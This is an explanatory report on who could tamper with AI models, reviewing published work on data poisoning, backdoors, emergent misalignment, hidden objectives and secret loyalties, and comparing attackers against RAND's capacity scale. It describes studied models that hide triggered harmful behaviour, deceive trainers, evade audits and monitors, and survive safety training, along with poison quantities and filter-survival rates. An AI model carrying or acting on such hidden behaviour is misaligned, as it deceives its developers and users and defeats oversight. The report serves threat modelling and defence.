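# How Attackers Are Graded, and Who Could Tamper with AI Models

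## What does it mean to tamper with an AI model, and why grade the attackers?

Tampering with an AI model means interfering with its development or distribution so that it behaves differently from how its developer or users intend. The altered model may perform worse, misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, or secretly favour somebody's interests. Researchers have built such models in the laboratory and published their methods, which raises the question of who else could do the same to a model that people use.

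Security specialists usually assess who could tamper with a system by grading attackers, because defences that stop a bored amateur will not stop an intelligence service, and a defender has to know which to plan for. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks attackers on a five-step scale of capacity. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS of techniques for attacking AI systems. Academic researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model, and newer policy papers list types of actor. How useful these approaches are depends on what tampering takes in practice, starting with how a model is made.

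### How developers make a language model, and where an attacker can change it

A language model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, with a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes how a model is developed in stages. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. This occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training is a smaller stage that shapes the model's behaviour. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then reward outputs they like and penalise the rest. Finally, they build the model into a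 product and release it, either as open weights that anyone can download or behind an interface that only passes text in and out. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which an attacker avoids by tampering with a developer's model instead of building one.

An attacker can tamper with a model at four points. One is the public text that developers will later scrape. Planting altered text there is a form of data poisoning, which means adding or changing training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider this relatively easy to attempt because it requires no access to the company. But the attacker can't control what happens to the text. Filters may discard it, the developer may never select it, and even if it is used in training,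 the model may not learn what the attacker intended. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". In an earlier essay on the same subject, Banerjee adds that the developer then has several chances during post-training to train out what the model learned from the poisoned text.

Banerjee and Aarne estimate how much text an attacker would have to publish to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. They start from an Anthropic experiment in which 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens (word fragments), were enough, and they suppose a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. One token in a thousand gets through, so the attacker must publish a thousand times as much: 287 million tokens, or roughly 250,000 documents. That is 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The estimate is a large extrapolation, from models of at most 13 billion weights to one of five trillion. Still, publishing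 enough text looks like the easy part of the attack, since an organisation could produce 250,000 documents. Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, has published millions of articles in a form that suits AI web crawlers, though Banerjee found no good evidence that they had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour.

Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider or someone who has already broken in. With that access, an attacker can study the filters and write data specifically to get past them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet this data less carefully because they expect attacks from the internet more than from their own staff. Outsiders still have some ways to poison the data, since some of it comes from outside vendors and some from users' ratings of the model's answers.

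An attacker with deeper access can change the weights or the code that produces them. Banerjee and Aarne give direct edits to the weights a low priority because they are easy to spot. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with snapshots saved during training. But both of those edits break the model, and a small edit with a narrow purpose may leave neither sign. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports a laboratory technique that plants a hidden behaviour through small changes, without retraining. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, where the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. This bypasses every check on the training data, but a developer can catch it by comparing the running model's checksum, a short value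 computed from the file, with that of the approved version.

The remaining place where tampering can happen is downstream of the developer, in the copies that reach users. Many organisations build on models and datasets from third parties, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, judge it impractical for any single organisation to vet them fully. An attacker can take an openly available model, alter it and pass it on without any contact with the company that made it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine. A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from poisoning, where the file contains no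 malicious program to find because the bad behaviour is part of what the model has learned.

### Theft and tampering

Information security has three classic aims, which are to keep information secret (confidentiality), to prevent unauthorised changes to data and systems (integrity), and to keep them running (availability). Much of the work on protecting AI models concerns theft. Stealing a model's weights violates confidentiality, while tampering with the model violates integrity.

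Someone stealing an AI model has to read its weights and copy a very large file out of the developer's systems, which leaves the developer's own model unchanged. A tamperer instead needs write access, meaning the ability to change training data, training code or weights, and may never see anything secret. Almost everyone already has write access to public web text, so a company could secure its weights perfectly and still have trained them on poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne point out that RAND's study of securing model weights provided a threat model (a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources) and a set of defences for theft, but that there is no equivalent for integrity, the protection of models from tampering.

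Tampering is also hard to undo. In ordinary software, an investigator can look for the altered line of code, but a poisoned model has only its weights, and training has adjusted all of them. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say that defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that the model is clean.

### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering by what it does for the attacker. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes the model advance the attacker's interests. They consider sabotage easier to carry out than subversion and fairly easy to detect, since developers measure performance anyway. Banerjee is a little less sure about detection, because some damage may not show up on benchmarks, and a fall in scores does not reveal its cause. The essay's precedent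 is Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings.

Subversion varies widely in severity. Systematic ideological bias, such as a model's leaning towards the Chinese Communist Party on every political subject, is at the mild end. Banerjee and Aarne worry about it least because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model about politics.

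A backdoor is harder to find. It is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, the model writes sound code until the trigger appears, then writes code with a security hole. A trigger that fires in many settings does more damage, but testers are more likely to find it before release. An obscure phrase is easier to hide but has an effect only where it occurs. For this reason, Banerjee is unsure how much to fear basic backdoors, and doubts that one set to fire in all American code would get through testing unnoticed.

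The far end of the range is the secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests across many situations without a trigger. An attacker who plants a backdoor fixes both the cue and the response in advance. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that an attacker who instills a secret loyalty supplies only a goal, and the model works out which actions would serve it and when acting would be too risky. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to do this, but thought that could soon change.

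Definitions of a secret loyalty vary. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also counts models that act only on a narrow trigger, provided that they serve an undisclosed party. By that definition, secret loyalties already exist. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, cites proofs of concept in open-weight models that escaped audits based on inputs and outputs alone. Those cases are narrow, and it is still an open question whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods. It seems better to keep the name for the broad kind, because an attacker may need quite different things to build each.

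Researchers disagree about how much planting a loyalty differs from planting a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne think that the poisoning technique could be identical, and that the difference lies mostly in the capability of the poisoned model. If so, attackers who can plant backdoors today will be able to plant loyalties later without improving their technique. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* expects loyalty to take substantially more poisoned data, because a goal has to carry over to situations that the data never covered, and more data gives filters more to catch. Its author treats this as a question for experiments to settle, and notes contrary findings in which models picked up surprisingly broad goals from little data.

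### Why researchers build these models, and why that is not yet an attack

Researchers build compromised models mainly to test defences, because they can't measure how well a backdoor detector works without models known to contain backdoors. Reese and colleagues' report describes the largest such exercise, TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency announced in 2019. Test teams produced compromised models and other teams tried to find them. Inspecting a model's weights worked best on small models and much worse on large ones, and a detector for image models often failed on language models. Other researchers want to know whether ordinary safety training would remove a hidden behaviour by accident. Anthropic tested a range of methods, and they failed to remove the behaviour.

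The part of this research that might help an attacker is the construction method, a published procedure for deliberately producing a misaligned or backdoored model. When a reader of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* objected that the work looked very dual-use, one of the authors agreed, and suggested building the models and publishing the study of them without saying how they were made. The author also argued that defences have to mature before real attacks arrive, and knew of no better way to achieve that than artificial stress tests.

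Even with a full recipe, an attacker has a harder task than a researcher, who owns the model, picks the data, runs the training and can start again when it fails. The attacker has to get the data or weights into somebody else's system, make the behaviour survive any later training, get it past the developer's tests and, for a backdoor, deliver the trigger to the right place. The gap is smallest when the attacker passes copies on to users, because the attacker then also starts with their own model. The hard part in that case is persuading anyone worth attacking to use the copy.

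Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but that nobody has established that tampering is feasible in practice. Some of the experts they survey argue that more capable models will make tampering more dangerous and hidden objectives harder to detect, while others believe that security measures will be enough to protect AI systems.

Banerjee and Aarne sound much more certain, and write that attacks on integrity are already happening in the wild. Their example is Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories that went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which gave users a way around its safety rules. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote. Banerjee's earlier essay gives a different example involving Pliny, in which xAI's model Grok 4 accidentally picked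 up a similar weakness from Pliny's posts on X. At that time, Banerjee knew of no evidence of deliberate poisoning. Taken at face value, the DeepSeek case shows that one outsider can get a crude backdoor into a production model through public data. It does not show covert control over what the model does for other people, which is what most of the worry is about, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

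### What a grading of attackers has to state

A grading needs to specify five things about each kind of attacker before we can tell who could turn a construction method into a real attack. We can use the same five things to judge any framework.

1. Access: which of the four places the attacker can reach, and whether they can write there or only read. An engineer on the training team and a stranger with a website are not points on one line.
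2. Machine-learning skill. Breaking into a network is one trade and making a behaviour survive training is another. When Banerjee and Aarne rate states "very high" on technical capability, the evidence they list is unpatched software flaws and tradecraft, which is the first trade only.
3. Resources, meaning money, people, time and computing power. Publishing poisoned web pages is cheap. Training a convincing replacement for a leading model is not.
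4. Motive, including what the attacker stands to lose. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of main threats because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort.
5. Evidence of real use: whether anyone of this kind has done it outside a laboratory, on purpose. Intent matters because models also go wrong unaided. In July 2025 users found Grok 4 consulting Elon Musk's stated views before it answered some political questions, and xAI, Musk's own company, called the behaviour unintended. Reese and colleagues found "natural" trojans too, weaknesses that work like backdoors and that a model picks up from ordinary data with no attacker involved.

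## What did the published experiments require of the people who ran them?

Researchers who build compromised models have permission to train them, and hardly any have to get past anyone's defences. Some train a model from scratch on text they have poisoned. Others fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a small set of examples, using either an open-weight model or a company's paid fine-tuning service. Their budgets are a poor guide to an attacker's. When an outsider poisons public web text, for instance, the developer pays for the training run.

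### Sleeper Agents

The usual starting point is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained models to behave helpfully until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to write code with security holes or turn hostile. They then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalise it. Reese and colleagues recount that the behaviour survived all three methods. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers.

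This is evidence about persistence, and we can learn little from it about who could get the behaviour into a model. The team worked inside the company on its own models. They wrote the data and ran the training, but did not plant anything in pre-training, where an outsider would have to start. The nearest real attacker is an insider, or someone who has stolen an insider's access. The method is not difficult for that person, and Banerjee and Aarne class it as a simple technique. They add that the trigger is in the training data in plain text, where a colleague might read it.

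*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites later work in which simple probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected sleeper agents of this type. Whether probes would catch a model trained to evade them is an open question.

### How many poisoned documents a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the outsider's route in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the experiment behind Banerjee and Aarne's estimate. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the corpus. They also tried other corpus sizes for the two smaller models and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was very crude,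 making the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. It failed with 100 documents but worked about equally well at every model size with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens (Banerjee and Aarne used a lower figure, 287,000). Those 420,000 tokens are 0.0035% of the 12 billion that the smallest model was normally trained on and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest. The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller.

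Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus, for example 0.1%. The number of documents is then the percentage times the size of the corpus, divided by the length of a document. At 1,680 tokens each, the two assumptions come apart like this:

| Size of the training corpus | Documents needed if the count is constant | Documents needed at a constant 0.1% |
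|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 250 | about 155,000 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 250 | about 60 million |

Because the attack takes a constant number of poisoned documents, an attacker needs no more of them to target the most valuable models, which train on the most text. If it took a constant percentage of the corpus instead, size would protect those models, and only an organisation able to fill a noticeable part of the web could try. The defender's work does grow with the corpus. Someone checking a random sample has to read 1/250 of the corpus before expecting to find a single poisoned document, which is about a billion tokens of the 260-billion-token corpus and 400 billion tokens of the 100-trillion-token one. For grading attackers, the constant count makes resources much less important, and access and skill more important.

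The bottom row of the table is an extrapolation to a corpus almost 400 times as large as any that Souly and colleagues used. But they found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again determined how well the attack worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same with GPT-3.5, which they accessed through OpenAI's paid service.

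The experiment was expensive. By the usual rule of thumb (six arithmetic operations per weight per token), the largest run took about 2 × 10²² operations. That is very roughly 14,000 hours on one H100, a standard data-centre chip, or tens of thousands of dollars of rented time for one of the 72 models. The money was spent on finding out that 250 documents are enough and 100 are not, and anyone can now read that result for free. An attacker who posts 250 documents pays none of these training costs.

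Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack. They put the documents straight into the corpus, so no filter could remove them. They also did not put the pre-trained models through realistic post-training, and in a side experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The backdoor they tested makes a model produce gibberish on cue, which seems of little use to an attacker beyond disrupting a service in places where the attacker can already insert text.

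### Getting through the filter and through post-training

Two teams have since worked on the missing steps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text would reach the corpus if an attacker left it in comments on other people's web pages. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their copies, and ran the pages through an open-source developer's filters, without posting anything on real sites. Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. Of the comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. At these rates, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so placing 250 documents would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider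 feasible with automation.

That is close to the one-in-a-thousand survival rate that Banerjee and Aarne supposed, but the agreement is partly coincidence, because most of the loss comes from pages that don't accept comments. About 4% of the poisoned comments that are posted get through the filters, which are designed to remove bad writing, not poison. Large companies may filter differently, and outsiders don't know how they do it.

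The effect of the text that did get through mostly faded. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data poisoned to favour one company over its rival. The biggest run took about nine hours on four server nodes. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens shifted the 1.3-billion-weight model's preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary post-training. Larger size helped the defender, since the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept under 15%.

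Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the reverse. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used three stages of clean post-training to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. They designed the poison to make the agent take a harmful action whenever a trigger appeared. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the 4-billion-weight agent took the harmful action at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents practically never took it, and they did as well as clean agents on tests of ability.

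This is the best evidence so far that an outsider's poison can survive to do something an attacker might want. But 0.1% of the corpus in this experiment meant around 500,000 documents, two thousand times the 250 reported elsewhere. The 92.7% success rate was for a trigger made of ordinary text that appears in the target's own work. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent will read it. Hu and colleagues also tried a much smaller dose of 2,500 documents, with the rare string only and in a single run, and success fell to 1.4%, from 20.0% in the matching run at the full dose. So the finding that 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish should not be assumed to hold for behaviour that is useful to an attacker.

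The choice of trigger also shows how hard it is to control when a backdoor acts. If the trigger is ordinary text, the attacker doesn't have to deliver it, but must know the target's working environment well enough to predict what text will appear there, and hope that it seldom appears elsewhere. A rare string gives the attacker better control over timing, but getting it in front of the model requires a second break-in, or at least a second trick.

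Post-training removed one team's poison, a general preference, but not the other's, a backdoor. Neither team tested why. The most likely explanation is that a general preference comes up constantly in ordinary conversation, so ordinary training corrects it, but clean post-training data never contains the trigger needed to correct a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe earlier work that only partly fits this explanation. Of four kinds of poison at 0.1% of the corpus, three survived post-training, including a general false belief, and a gibberish backdoor survived at 0.001%. If the explanation is even partly right, it is bad news for developers, because post-training would mostly remove the behaviours that testers would have noticed anyway.

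### Fine-tuning on a small budget

Fine-tuning experiments take far less computing power, and a competent student could run the ones in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. Each run took three to nine hours on at most four workstation-class chips, so it used at most 36 chip-hours. To save memory, they trained a small add-on to the weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model.

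Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models pick up harmful behaviour more readily, and on average they do. The trend was statistically significant for two of the three behaviours, obeying harmful requests and taking on a political slant. For the third, a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, the trend was in the same direction but could have been chance (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less. Excluding that family makes the trend significant for the backdoor too, but it is questionable to exclude a family that contradicts the trend. Most of the commercial GPT models tested did not learn the backdoor, and the exception, GPT-4o mini, learned it only moderately and at the highest dose. The result is therefore weakest for the behaviour that would matter most to a tamperer. The doses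 were also very high by the standards of web poisoning.

An attacker who repeats such an experiment changes only one copy of a model. To harm anyone else, the attacker needs a victim to fine-tune a model on the poisoned examples or download the altered copy. OpenAI's moderation system detected and disabled some of the models that Bowen and colleagues made through its service, so an attacker who uses a company's training service can be detected.

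Emergent misalignment takes about as little effort to produce, and its results are much odder. Betley and colleagues introduced the name in a 2025 paper for broad misbehaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and talked about harming people and taking over the world.

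How often this happens depends on which questions and models are chosen. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions picked for their interesting answers, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models of up to 671 billion weights, training each on 5,400 examples for 43 steps. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect in both of their runs. It tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

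Other results make emergent misalignment look easier to produce. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the effect from code to bad advice, and every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work that produced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and that found a single adapter of the smallest possible size was enough. Schreiber and Goldstein's low count is for insecure code, so these findings do not really contradict it. The kind of data seems to matter a great deal, and large models appear more prone to the effect whichever kind is used.

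Emergent misalignment would make a poor weapon. It has no trigger and serves nobody in particular, and testing would quickly expose a model that tells strangers it wants to rule the world. Somebody might use it to embarrass a company. It is relevant to this question more indirectly, because it shows that a few thousand narrow examples can change a model's behaviour in areas the examples didn't cover.

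### Behaviour that the training data does not show

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) took that idea further. In an inductive backdoor, the model works out the trigger, the behaviour or both by generalising from its examples, so neither has to be in the data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the experiments. In one, GPT-4.1 learned to answer questions about birds using 208 now-obsolete names from an 1838 book, and began to behave in general like someone from the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models. In the other, 90 poisoned examples gave a model a persona that appeared everywhere, and adding 3,000 harmless examples confined the persona to prompts with the trigger.

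The attack requires the same access and cost as any small fine-tuning job. The skill required is harder to rate, because someone has to guess how a model will generalise, and there is no established method for doing that. The attack is easy to conceal, since a reviewer who reads every example may find nothing wrong with any of them. But the attacker still needs to be an insider or a supplier to plant the examples. Making a model adopt a Victorian manner is also of no use to an attacker, and it is a large step from that to a behaviour worth the effort.

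Clarke and colleagues found that mixing harmless data with poison can make the poison more effective. In their main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in response to prompts that carried a trigger. A second copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, answered in German 0% of the time after training on those lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German to 72% of prompts with the trigger and to none without it. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, never raised the rate above 4%. For the smaller Gemma-3-4b model, adding clean lists raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

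Their explanation starts from an ambiguity. In the poisoned examples the task (continuing a list) and the trigger always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the German, and training tends to settle on the task because it is the larger part of the prompt. Clean examples have the same task and no German, which rules the task out and leaves the trigger. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model, where the fraction of the trait that shows up when the trigger is present is

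L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. The values of a and c are illustrative, so the closeness of these results to the measured 0% and 72% isn't independent support for the formula. The formula does show why clean data can't make up for too little poison, since L never exceeds 1/(1 + c/n_p), however large n_c becomes. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples.

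The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at small tasks, each with a system prompt that asked for cheating. Under that prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When they kept the training set at 970 examples but poisoned only a fifth of them, the rate was 15.7%.

A company that tests each batch of data separately could pass a batch that becomes harmful in the mixture. Developers add clean data themselves, but the attack works only if that data resembles the poison. When the team replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the German disappeared completely. An attacker would therefore have to know what else is going into the mixture, or supply both the clean data and the poison. The number-list version also works only between copies of the same base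 model, so an attacker would need access to the model that the target is about to train. Nobody has tried any of this in pre-training or with full fine-tuning of a large model.

### Hidden objectives and loyalties

Most of the behaviours described so far are simple, and there is much less evidence about models with hidden aims. In an Anthropic-led project, Marks and colleagues (2025) had one team train a model with a hidden objective and asked others, with different amounts of access, to find it. Lamerton and Roger report that methods that look inside the model could recover such an objective, but that asking the model about it worked 0% of the time under realistic conditions. The builders had full access to the model and its training, so the project shows that a well-equipped team can build such a model and that another well-equipped team can sometimes find the objective. The project tested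 auditors and did not require anyone to secretly insert the objective into someone else's model.

Lamerton and Roger came closer to what a political attacker might want. They fine-tuned Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician when talking to users who already leaned that way, and to behave normally with everybody else. The training set held 60,237 conversations written by other AI models. All three models showed the behaviour in about 70% of the conversations where it was supposed to appear, and in very few of the others. For comparison, they also trained the 7-billion-weight model to have an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply, which worked every time after 896 training examples.

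That is a difference of more than sixty to one, which supports the view that a loyalty needs much more data than a backdoor. This bears on the dispute over whether planting a loyalty takes a better technique or just a more capable model. Banerjee and Aarne could answer that a far more capable model would fill in the gaps by itself. Emergent misalignment gives them some support, since a little data had very broad effects there, but those effects were undirected. Getting a model to generalise in one person's favour, with discretion, seems to take more data than getting it to generalise at all. Within the range of model sizes that Lamerton and Roger tested, size made no difference.

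Even this narrow loyalty was fragile. An automated auditor that had been told the politician and the conditions held its own conversations with the models, and the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of those conversations. This measure is rough, because an untrained version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations. When the researchers diluted the poison with ordinary conversations, the behaviour almost disappeared under the same kind of audit. The poison was also fairly visible. A cheap AI monitor read 100 training conversations at each of three dilutions and gave its most worrying rating to only three to seven each time. Between a third and 71% of the conversations with that rating were poisoned.

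There is much stronger evidence for planting simple triggered behaviours in models than for planting secret loyalties. Several teams have planted backdoors with fixed triggers in many model families, during both pre-training and fine-tuning. The evidence for narrow loyalties comes mainly from one study of one model family, and none of these experiments produced a broad loyalty.

### The requirements side by side

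The skill and cost columns describe what the researchers needed, with a note where an attacker would need something different.

| Result | Access assumed | Skill | Cost | What a real attacker would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agents | Full control of post-training at a developer | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Training runs on a company's own models | An insider's access, a way past colleagues who read the data, and delivery of the cue |
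| Constant count (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents placed directly in the corpus | Pre-training; an attacker would only write and post text | 72 pre-training runs; none of this falls on an attacker | Survival through filters and post-training, and a use for gibberish |
| Web comments (Graf and colleagues) | Public comment sections, in simulation | Web automation and pre-training | About nine hours on four server nodes for the largest run | An effect that lasts through post-training |
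| Poisoned agents (Hu and colleagues) | Up to 0.1% of the corpus | Pre-training and post-training; an attacker would write the poison without tests | Models of up to 4 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens | Around 500,000 documents that survive filtering, and knowledge of the target's environment |
| Larger models learn faster (Bowen and colleagues) | Free choice of 5,000 fine-tuning examples | Basic fine-tuning | At most 36 chip-hours a run | A victim who trains on the data or uses the altered copy |
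| Emergent misalignment | A fine-tuning service or open weights | Basic fine-tuning | About 6,000 examples | A trigger, a direction, and any chance of passing tests |
| Inductive backdoors | A fine-tuning service or open weights | Basic fine-tuning, plus a good guess at how the model will generalise | From 90 poisoned examples to a few thousand in all | Write access to private data, and a behaviour worth planting |
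| Diluted poison (Clarke and colleagues) | Control of the poison and of similar clean data | Fine-tuning and careful design of data | Adapters on models of 4 and 8 billion weights | Knowledge of the developer's mixture, and evidence that it works at scale |
| Hidden-objective audit | Full control of the model and its training | An expert team | In-house training of a purpose-built model | Write access to someone else's model, and cover from auditors who can look inside |
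| Narrow loyalty (Lamerton and Roger) | Open weights and free choice of data | Fine-tuning and large-scale data generation | 60,237 conversations; adapters on models of up to 32 billion weights | Write access to a valuable model, poison that monitors miss, and reliable behaviour in new settings |

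## How do RAND's five levels grade an attacker, and do they cover tampering?

RAND's scale grades attackers mainly by how many people, how much time and how much money they have, although most attackers would lack access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scale to work out what it would take to stop people stealing the weights of leading models. AI companies have since borrowed parts of it for their safety policies. Tampering has no scale of its own, so anyone grading tamperers is likely to start with this one.

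### The five levels

Nevo and colleagues call the levels operational capacity categories, or OC1 to OC5. The figures are rough upper limits for each.

| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
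| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure and no access; for the insider, significant access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
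| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

RAND grades individual operations, so one organisation can run operations at several levels. A capable hacker group is at OC2 when it attacks without a particular target, and may reach OC3 when it spends months on one company. The strongest states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a few priorities. Whether an AI company faces an OC4 or OC5 operation therefore depends partly on how badly a state wants its model.

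The budgets cover only the operation itself. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people working for a year is $100,000 each. That would pay for little beyond salaries, so the tools have to come from earlier spending. For this reason, Nevo and colleagues warn against judging an attack by its price. If a way of breaking into a web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, a state that already has one pays much less to use it again. The headcounts assume human labour, which AI agents may partly replace.

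### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Of the rest, six worked on information security for governments, six worked in the security industry, four were independent AI experts, and two specialised in insider threats.

With their help, the team listed 38 attack vectors, or separate ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from ordinary hacking and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. The team found real cases of the great majority. It included a few others because several experts vouched for secret cases, or because most of those who commented thought the attack was new but likely.

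The team then scored each attack from 1 to 5 at each capacity level. The score is the estimated chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with ordinary defences. A 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80%. The estimate combines three things: whether the company has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. Four of the 38 rows show how the scores vary:

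| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting one's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Even an amateur has about a 50% chance of tricking an employee, but almost no one except states can place a job candidate at the company. The supply-chain row, which is the closest to tampering, covers the outside machine-learning components a company uses. An amateur has at most a 20% chance of compromising them, a lone professional 20% to 40%, and an OC3 attacker 60% to 80%.

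A count of the scores above 1 shows where the scale rises most steeply. Ten attacks pass that mark at OC1, 15 at OC2, 29 at OC3, 37 at OC4 and all 38 at OC5. The biggest step is therefore from the lone professional to OC3, and only nine attacks are left for states alone. (Nevo and colleagues themselves give the number as eight in one chapter and about a dozen in the summary.)

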